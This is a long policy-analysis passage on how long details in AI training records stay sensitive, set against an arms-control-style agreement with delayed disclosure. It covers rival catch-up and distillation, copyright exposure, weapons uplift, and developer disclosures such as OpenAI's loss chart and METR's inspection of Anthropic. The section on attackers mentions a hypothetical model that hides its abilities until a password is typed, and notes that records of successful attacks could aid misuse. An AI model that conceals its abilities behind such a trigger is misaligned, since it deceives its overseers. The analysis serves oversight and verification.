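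The finding about scale may also be out of date. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a better model that OpenAI released within six months of it. Both numbers are very rough, and different estimation methods may explain some of the gap. Still, GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models because they had no data on how much computation the models used while reasoning. When they included these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier. The excluded models included o1, so the main result leaves out the best-known trade secret of the period.

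The company effects also don't measure how long a secret gives a company an advantage. Each company has one fixed effect for the whole period, so a secret that gave it an advantage for six months would mostly end up in the residual. The effects also include advantages that aren't secret, such as better engineers or a published method that few others copied. The 14–18% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of secret techniques.

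### Catching up without the recipe

A rival that has matched a model may still not know how the leading developer made it. The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, which requires only ordinary access to the leader's product. Buck and Anders think that developers of open-weight models have probably used a lot of distillation, and conclude that these developers' algorithms are further behind than their models' capabilities.

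If distillation explains much of the catching up, the measured gap depends on leaders selling access to their best models. Rivals could not distil from a model that a government kept inside a military laboratory, so a disclosure delay of a few months, based on the gap between commercial products, would be too short to protect it. The cybersecurity case is compatible with this explanation. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, but Z.ai could have learned from another strong model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had been selling access to since April.

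Rivals can also catch up by using more compute. xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, 12 weeks after o3's release. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, almost eight times its equally speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. If those estimates are roughly right, xAI would have gained a lot from OpenAI's training records even after matching o3, because the records might have let it train its next model with much less compute.

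Open-weight developers have usually caught up with the leading developers using less computation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and three months later DeepSeek released an updated R1 with practically the same score on Epoch AI's index. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek had used about an eighth of the computation. Even if efficiency in the field were improving sixfold a year, it would have improved only 1.6-fold in those three months, too little to explain the difference. DeepSeek may have had better methods than Anthropic, in which case it had little to learn from Anthropic's records. It may instead have saved the computation through distillation, which would mean those records could have taught it a lot. The scores and computation estimates fit both explanations, so the speed at which open-weight developers catch up can't by itself establish that a secret is worthless.

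The leader's secret is probably worth less to a rival that has found different methods of its own than to a beginner. As a rough guide, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested overlapped, delivering about two thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale, so a technique that saves twofold by itself might save 1.6-fold for a developer that already uses several others. This reduces the earlier concern about insights that are never superseded, but 1.6-fold is still a large saving on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

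Even developers who release their models for download conceal much of how they trained them. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone can run these models and study their architecture, but the developers still treat how they choose and prepare data as something to protect.

### Why the gap may be wider than it looks

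Followers may do better on tests than in real work. They can train for well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not, and a short question is easier to prepare for than a long project. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those. AISI's larger gap on long simulated attacks is consistent with this, but AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

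Release dates add a different error, because comparing them is accurate only if both sides wait equally long after training to release their models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so a rival three months behind the release would have been ten months behind the training run. Buck and Anders believe that competition has since made companies release models sooner. Followers hold models back too. In July 2026, AISI was still waiting for the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already announced.

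An agreement could avoid some of this uncertainty by starting the delay on the day a model becomes publicly available, or on the day a rival matches it. But a developer that never released its model would then never have to open its records. The agreement would also need a final disclosure deadline counted from the training run, and the open-weight gap is little help in choosing one.

### Do companies hold much secret technique?

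Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". Their main evidence is that open-weight models stay close behind despite less computation and worse data. Buck estimates that an employee's private information would be about as useful to him as knowing everything that will become public or be rumoured over the next 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he did not run a proper survey.

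The estimate is of limited relevance to rival developers because Buck was asking how much inside information would help a well-connected safety researcher. He ranks algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of information for that purpose, but a rival would care most about the exact settings and data mixtures that he considers unimportant. His argument from open-weight models is also weaker if distillation explains why they are so close to the leading models, a possibility he acknowledges in a footnote.

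Mertens and colleagues instead conclude from their company effects that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, cites their study as a reason catch-up could slow substantially. In that model, the followers still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. The two views can be reconciled, since a company can have many small techniques that together save a lot of computation without any single idea that would surprise its competitors. A training record would expose all of those techniques at once, whereas gossip and published papers reveal them one by one.

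Buck and Anders also expect secrecy to matter more if AI begins to speed up AI research. A company with a secure lead would feel less pressure to release its models, and rumours might become scarce. More progress would happen during each month of delay, so methods might become obsolete sooner. But with no new product to imitate and fewer leaks, rivals could take longer to discover the methods that remained useful.

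## Which training details stay sensitive for years?

Some details in a leading model's training records stay sensitive for years, even if a rival matches the model within months and probably has much less to gain from the records by then. A few techniques remain useful in every later model. Other details are sensitive for reasons that have little to do with competition, such as lawsuits or weapons. Extending a delay by six months may do very little to make either kind safer to disclose.

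### Insights that carry over to later models

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model, because a stolen insight can help the thief build better models, while a stolen model falls behind as better ones appear.

The transformer is the clearest example. Google researchers published it in 2017, and developers were still basing their leading language models on it nine years later. Suppose Google had kept it secret and an agreement had forced the company to open its records after two years. Inspectors would have read about the transformer in 2019, when it still had at least seven years of use left.

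A developer may not know which of its insights will stay valuable, and learning from human feedback is an example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, after using it on simulated robots and video games. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had used the method to make large language models follow instructions, and ChatGPT came out later that year. If a developer had kept the method secret and considered revealing it in 2020, it could easily have misjudged the value of a three-year-old technique for training game-playing programs.

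These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People remember them because they lasted, so they don't show what share of insights last. Their inventors also published them, so nobody knows how long a company could have kept them secret. Reasoning models were a comparably important advance, and OpenAI had them to itself for only about four months after releasing o1. Still, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could explain to two innovations, so a few lasting insights may account for much of a training record's value.

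Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term transferability for how easily an insight carries over to other kinds of model, hardware and task. They use it to judge how attractive an insight is to thieves, but it is probably also a rough guide to how long the insight stays sensitive, since a technique that works on many designs is more likely to remain useful after the next redesign. An agreement could require early disclosure of settings that suit only one model and keep transferable techniques sealed. But inspectors may need some of those techniques. The architecture was the detail worth keeping secret in 2017, for example, and inspectors cannot calculate how much computation a run used without knowing it.

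### Know-how that is slow to copy

In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that people trying to steal them "may be succeeding".

John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei about that remark a few months later on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Amodei replied that some secrets are like that, but that know-how and the ability to build complex things matter more as the field matures. Other companies tend to discover the simple ideas before long. He called methods that are hard to engineer or tedious to get right "substantially more defensible", because they are harder to leak when a group of people holds the knowledge.

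Amodei had a reason to stress different points, since he was asking the government to help protect AI companies when he spoke at the Council and discussing how a company like his could keep its lead when he spoke on the podcast. But the two remarks are compatible, and the second matches Mansfield's finding that know-how from long experience made some products expensive to imitate.

An audit could weaken the protection that Amodei describes. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a custom training pipeline can have tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to steal than an idea that fits in a sentence. A developer preparing for an audit would gather that code in one place, with the settings and logs needed to understand it. If inspectors got a copy, they would have more than a departing employee could remember. They would learn much less from reading it for a week in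 a closed room, and their engineers at home would still have to adapt what they learned to different chips and software. For this kind of detail, how inspectors get access probably matters more than how long disclosure is delayed.

A developer could not count on the courts to undo the damage. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property rights give AI technology little protection. But in June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had offered no plausible grounds for thinking that OpenAI knowingly took or used secrets brought over by xAI's former employees. Proving that a foreign laboratory had used something an inspector saw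 would probably be even harder.

Know-how doesn't stay sensitive forever, though. Amodei told the Council that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as leading American companies, so rivals can build up this ability. Know-how about one generation of chips also loses value when developers replace those chips. One to three years is a reasonable but rough guess for how long most engineering know-how stays sensitive.

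### Where the data came from

The lasting risk in disclosing the sources of training data is legal. The largest example so far is a class action that three authors brought against Anthropic in 2024 over pirated copies of books. A judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Several appeals have followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The law allows awards of up to $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for that many books, although the court doubted that so large a verdict would be upheld.

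An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. The liability therefore came from the source of the files, regardless of how good the model was or whether anyone had overtaken it. That source might not appear in the record of a training run. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes Anthropic's statement that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. If so, the evidence was in the company's download records and file stores.

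The old records also remain sensitive after the settlement, because it covers only the acquisition and copying of listed books up to 25 August 2025. Writers whose books are not listed can still sue, and so can anyone with a claim about what the models produce.

Copyright owners in the United States have three years to sue after a claim arises. Eleven federal appeals courts count from the day the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. In *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), a musician sued over uses of his songs going back ten years. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that this discovery rule was correct, and held that an owner who sues in time can recover damages no matter how old the infringement is.

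Under that rule, secrecy can extend the deadline for suing. If a developer copies pirated books in January 2024 and publishes its records in January 2027, authors who had no way of finding out sooner can sue until January 2030. If the developer had published immediately, their time would have run out in January 2027, so the delay postpones the lawsuit without making it less likely.

Three dissenting justices thought that, under the statute, the time limit for suing almost certainly starts when the copying happens. If the Court adopts their view, the claims in this example would expire just as the records were disclosed, so a three-year delay would work very well for the developer. But the dissenters accepted that discovery rules ordinarily apply to fraud and concealment, and copying the same books again for a later model could create new claims.

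Lower courts have already applied the discovery rule to AI training. In April 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss newspapers' claims over copying that OpenAI had done more than three years before they sued. OpenAI had cited articles from 2019 and 2020 as proof that its use of the newspapers' work was common knowledge. The Global Legal Post's *US judge refuses OpenAI's motion to dismiss* reports that the judge was not convinced those articles would have alerted the newspapers to the copying they were suing over. The surviving claims include the training of GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Fashion Law's *New York Times Clears First Legal Hurdle in Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Those models had little commercial value left by 2025. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

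#### Do data summaries expose liability or trade secrets?

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write that developers became secretive about data to gain a competitive advantage and "skirt liability". They reviewed five published summaries, several from open-source developers, and judged four adequate. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the European Commission did not yet have the power to enforce the rule.

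Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that proper summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets, because all the major developers start with much the same public text. It suggests that companies are waiting for someone else to publish first and may not want to admit how similar their data are, but it does not mention fear of lawsuits.

xAI disagrees about the trade secrets. It sued to block a California law that also requires a public summary, arguing that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", as Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta*. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*. The judge found the trade-secret argument too abstract, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California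 AI training data law* reports. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Much of this disagreement depends on how detailed the disclosure is. A list of sources that included a pirate library could be enough for a lawsuit, but competitors would learn little from it that they could not guess. A developer's filters and the proportions in which it mixes its sources would be more useful to competitors, and are mostly irrelevant to a copyright claim. Publishing a short summary is therefore probably a greater legal risk than a competitive one. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot compare the closed developers' datasets, and xAI's argument has so far failed for lack of specifics.

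In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptions of a dataset from membership access, which is the ability to check whether a given document is in it. They found no current policy that requires membership access. A full training record would let inspectors check for any book or article, so it poses a much greater legal risk than anything current policies require.

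Because waiting may not reduce that hazard, an agreement would need to deal with it directly, for instance by forbidding inspectors to pass what they learn to private litigants, though authors would have good reason to object. Court orders can also interfere with preserving records. The Anthropic settlement requires the company to destroy the pirated files and all copies, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. A developer under such an order could not keep the files sealed for a later audit unless the court made an exception.

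### Details that help attackers

Information about a model's safeguards stays sensitive for as long as people use the model, even if the model is far behind the frontier. Training records may show which dangerous requests a developer taught the model to refuse, how any additional filters work, and which attacks succeeded in testing. An attacker could try those attacks first. In the earlier example of a model that hides its abilities until a user types a password, the training data would probably contain the password.

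Developers can't count on fixing every weakness before the records come out. Amodei told the Council that nobody can be sure what a model will do before many people have used it, and that formal verification, which can prove some properties of ordinary code, does not work for these models. A developer might therefore wrongly believe it had fixed a fault described in an old test report.

Details of the training data can also help attackers. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may memorise text it does not normally reproduce, and that people who try to extract this text can recover some of it. Someone with a list of the training documents would know what to look for, such as a particular person's medical history.

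Training details that reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards stay sensitive until the last model with that weakness leaves service. This may take years, because developers can reuse safety data and methods in later models, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Inspectors checking a cap on computation don't need these details, so an agreement could keep them sealed until the model leaves service. Inspectors looking for hidden abilities would need them much sooner.

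It is uncertain how much the records would add to what attackers can already find by trial and error. The gain is probably small for a public chatbot that thousands of people are trying to break, and larger for a model that few outsiders can use.

### Methods that make weapons easier to build

A secret loses competitive value as others catch up, but a method that helps people build weapons can become more dangerous with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite earlier warnings that certain insights could let non-experts develop dangerous capabilities. Amodei said his threshold for concern was a model that could guide an unskilled person through biological, chemical or radiological work that now takes something like a doctorate in virology. He estimated that this would raise the number of people able to do such destructive things from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

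He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of model performance falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $160,000 in three years. A method published after a three-year delay would come out when far more people could afford to use it.

Publication becomes less harmful if the method is already widely known, or if defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA have improved enough. A fixed delay guarantees neither, so a review by people who know the current defences makes more sense than an automatic release date. The case for long secrecy still relies on expert warnings about what might happen. Many insights also make models better at everything, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it an open question whether society gains or loses when these insights spread.

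Evidence that a developer followed the rules can itself be dangerous to disclose. A developer that has obeyed a ban on pathogen data might want to show inspectors a list of the papers it removed, but that list would help someone trying to make a weapon. Delaying its release would not solve this problem, but a program that checked the training data and reported only whether it complied with the ban would.

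### What an old recipe is worth to a rival state

A company mostly cares whether its product is better than its rivals', but a government may also care whether an adversary gets a capability at all. The recipe for a year-old model that is good at hacking may be worth little to a company whose customers want the best model, yet it could give a state its first effective AI hacking tool.

The state would still need chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without them could sell the recipe to a better-equipped country or use it to close one specific gap. Efficiency secrets are especially useful to a state that has engineers but is short of chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American export controls on advanced chips had perhaps tripled the cost of computation for Chinese developers. A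 training record that showed them how to get the same results with a third of the computation would offset that increase. By the head-start formula, such a saving equals a year of progress if efficiency triples annually and a little over seven months if it grows sixfold.

#### Old designs in military service

If a military used a model in a drone, the list of images used to train it would stay sensitive until the military retired the system. An adversary that knew which images the developer had used could look for disguises that the model had never seen. Armed forces often keep equipment for decades. The F-16 fighter entered service in the late 1970s and is still flying. Software is easier to replace, but a military that has spent years testing a model may be reluctant to change it.

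Training details may also become more sensitive during the delay if a military adopts a company's model after training. On Cheeky Pint, Amodei discussed a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. An agreement could exempt models in military use from disclosure, but a state could then hide a forbidden training run by calling it military.

#### Aschenbrenner's warning

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not help China much, but that the methods then in development could be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could protect these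 secrets.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a 10-fold to 100-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 15 to 31 months. The best Chinese open-weight models have mostly been two to seven months behind. Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning to be among the methods that mattered most, and about seven months after his warning, DeepSeek published its own account of how to use it for reasoning.

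The small gap might mean he was right about leaks. He cited the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI code from Google, and Amodei's later remark shows that even the head of a leading laboratory could not rule out successful theft. But rivals could also have caught up through distillation or their own research, and we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

His expectation that developers would drift far apart has held up less well. He could answer that they would have drifted apart with better security, which nobody has tested. He pointed out that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. But AI companies, unlike those firms, usually sell a product that rivals can learn from. The comparison is therefore more convincing for a model that a government keeps to itself, and an agreement covering such models should probably assume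 that their secrets last for years.

### Shelf lives by type of detail

The shelf lives in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements. They run from the model's release unless the table gives another end point.

| Type of detail | Why it is sensitive | Likely shelf life | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that outsiders can infer from the product | Competition | Weeks to months | Moderate: rivals' catch-up times and the o1 case |
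| Simple changes to a known design | Competition | Months | Moderate: catch-up times and Amodei's account |
| Broadly useful insights that leave no visible trace | Competition and military advantage | Years | Weak: the best examples are insights that their inventors published |
| Engineering know-how and working code | Competition and military advantage | One to three years | Weak: interviews and older studies of other industries |
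| Data filters and mixing proportions | Competition | Months to years | Weak: developers guard them, but nobody has measured their value |
| Sources of the data | Copyright claims | Years, until claims expire or the parties settle | Strong for the United States, though the Supreme Court has not settled the discovery rule |
| Safeguards and known weaknesses | Attacks on models in use | Years, until the last affected model leaves service | Judgement only |
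| Methods that lower barriers to weapons | Misuse by anyone | Years, with no natural end | Weak: expert warnings |
| Design of a model in military service | Countermeasures by an adversary | Years, until the system retires | Judgement only |

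## What do leading developers reveal late, and what do they still withhold?

We can check these shelf lives against what developers disclose voluntarily. Leading developers have released some old results, papers and weights, usually after several months to a year, but they rarely publish how they made an old model. Their disclosures are better evidence of shelf life than their silence, because a company can have many reasons to keep quiet about something that has lost its commercial value.

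### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (2022). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the developer shows the model the start of a text and looks up the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test.

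OpenAI used its own code as the test because it knows that nobody else has a copy and that its models have not trained on it. It revealed this choice long before it revealed the results. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase the best test they had.

The table's values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token.

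| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

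The chart also includes a current internal model that OpenAI has not released, so it is only partly a case of delayed disclosure. The downside Pachocki describes probably comes mostly from disclosing the recent points. A competitor gains little from learning GPT-3.5's loss, except a baseline for judging the newer models.

Some of the old points would have been more sensitive when they were new. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training stages and from reasoning models. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. This would have been useful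 to a rival deciding in 2024 how to divide its chips between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it was old news by November 2026.

The disclosure was also more flattering by then, because OpenAI's losses had begun to fall quickly again. I know of no evidence that this affected the timing, and Pachocki gives a different reason. But a company that chooses when to disclose can wait until an embarrassing period has passed, which an agreement with fixed dates would prevent.

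#### What outsiders could infer

Staff at the evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, about seven times the earlier rate, after a break in February 2026. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

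This finding depended on the recent data points. If OpenAI had published the same chart with a one-year lag, the data would have ended in November 2025, three months before the break, and METR would have seen only the slow decline. With a six-month lag, METR would have had three months of data after the break. A lag that makes the record easier for the developer to publish can also remove the part that matters most for safety, and this problem gets worse as progress speeds up.

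The record does not explain the acceleration. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, starting with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026. If gw is right, the steep section is mostly a one-off catch-up. Knowing how much computation went into each model would help to test that. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which OpenAI's chart leaves out.

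gw's comment also shows how much a competitor could reconstruct. By combining the chart with public remarks, gw estimated that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and compared this with outside estimates of three to four months for a very large training run. A rival could use such a timetable to guess when the next model is due, though not how to build it.

There are also technical reasons for caution. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. General capability indices show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*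 (2026), METR suggested in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, but called this a hypothesis.

To check the losses in the chart, an inspector would need the base models and the test code, and OpenAI chose that code because it is secret.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic followed OpenAI within two weeks. On 4 December, its chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), describing this as "responding in kind". Mowshowitz had already called on Anthropic and other developers to follow OpenAI's example. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have made Anthropic's easier, perhaps because staying silent had begun to look worse. A company also gives up less by revealing its position when its main rival has just done the same.

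Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not measure reinforcement learning. Lorica highlights Anthropic's concerns that developers held back by a limit on loss would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz points out, different test data and different ways of splitting text produce different scores.

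Kaplan's remarks about computation may be more useful for verification than the curve. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of these models. He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders had to rely on the finished products to make those estimates, and their errors support the case for giving inspectors access to the records.

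Anthropic also disclosed this detail fairly early, when the models were less than a year old and not yet obsolete. It limited the information by giving an upper bound for a group of models instead of a figure for each. A competitor gets the useful information that Anthropic's methods are efficient, but cannot work out how much any one technique saves. An inspector needs only a bound to check some rules, so developers can sometimes disclose less precise figures instead of delaying disclosure.

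### Old papers and old weights

Google DeepMind's reported policy is closer to a fixed delay. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month hold on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made its internal review stricter. Six months is near the top of the two-to-seven-month range for the open-weight gap, so DeepMind's managers may have made a similar estimate of how long a typical result keeps them ahead.

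But the six-month hold applies only to papers that the company is willing to publish. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine Google releasing the transformer papers today. If that is right, DeepMind's most valuable results have no release date. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4. DeepMind would withhold such a paper to protect its reputation, not to slow rivals in copying a technique.

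xAI has released whole models late. In March 2024 it published the weights of Grok-1, about five months after finishing the model's main training. In August 2025 it published those of Grok 2.5, which its founder, Elon Musk, described as the company's best model of the previous year. By then xAI was selling Grok 4. The licence for the later release forbids people to use the model to train other AI models, so xAI still saw some competitive risk in a model that was about a year old.

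These releases disclosed the architecture but not the training data or the code that produced the weights. Musk's motives also complicate this case, because he had sued OpenAI a few weeks before the Grok-1 release, partly for abandoning openness, and would have looked inconsistent if xAI had kept everything closed.

xAI's behaviour is most informative when we compare its treatment of different details. The same company that gave away an old model's weights went to court to avoid publishing even a summary of its training data. It evidently does not regard a model's age as enough to make everything about it harmless. The contrast fits the earlier conclusion that architecture ages faster than data, although legal exposure could explain it as well as trade secrets can.

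### OpenAI's silence about GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a developer still withholding details of an old model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. It omitted the model's size, hardware, training computation and data details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI does not appear to have officially disclosed the architecture since. Outsiders commonly describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, but this description is based on leaks and estimates.

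OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, and many downloadable models are now better. GPT-4's full design is therefore very unlikely to give a leading competitor much of an advantage, so OpenAI's silence about it doesn't show that it has kept its value for more than three years.

A company has a reason to publish an old record only if

*b* > *v* + *r* + *e*,

where *b* is the benefit of publishing, *v* is the competitive value that the record still has, *r* is the expected legal cost and *e* is the cost of preparing the release. Only *v* falls reliably with time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *v* starts at $100 million and halves every six months, while *b* is $2 million, *r* is $5 million and *e* is $1 million. After 45 months, roughly GPT-4's age, *v* is down to about half a million dollars. The company still does not publish, and never will, because the legal and practical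 costs alone are three times the benefit. Without the legal cost it would publish after about 40 months.

A secret that loses half its value in six months can still stay unpublished indefinitely. OpenAI did release one old fact about GPT-4, its pretraining loss, once it wanted other developers to adopt the same measure. This suggests that developers withhold some old details only because they have no reason to publish them, and that an agreement could give them one.

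By the same reasoning, publication shows only that the remaining downsides were smaller than the benefit to that company at that time. It doesn't show that the downsides were close to zero, and Pachocki openly says that for OpenAI they were not.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The clearest recent example of continued secrecy comes from an inspection that Anthropic invited, in which METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

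METR had unusually wide access. A passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computation used for each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Much of this is what an inspector would need to verify a limit on AI development.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of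 the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

Readers can examine only part of the evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

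METR's redaction summary gives no date on which Anthropic will lift the redactions. Setting dates would have been a useful test of delayed disclosure, because Anthropic would have had to estimate how long each item would stay sensitive. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted every classified document to carry such a date. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so some of the underlying data may be more than two years old. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic redacted any of the oldest material.

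#### What the missing evidence could have settled

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later, in which case AI doing research would account for less of the speed-up. The redacted measurements of reinforcement learning might help decide between these explanations.

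DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after its release, but if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic, one of the world's most capable developers, did not get the full gain until late 2025. This would support the estimate that engineering know-how has a shelf life of one to three years, although Anthropic may simply have had other priorities.

Replacing a model's name with a neutral label does not always hide its identity. METR's public chart showed unreleased Anthropic models under names such as "Model 2". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and inferred that each had the same pretraining as the public model it matched. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay also guessed from the timing and high score of another unreleased model that it belonged to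 Anthropic's Mythos series. These are guesses, but a developer may want to withhold details that look harmless separately because outsiders can combine them in this way.

#### The public and private versions of a risk report

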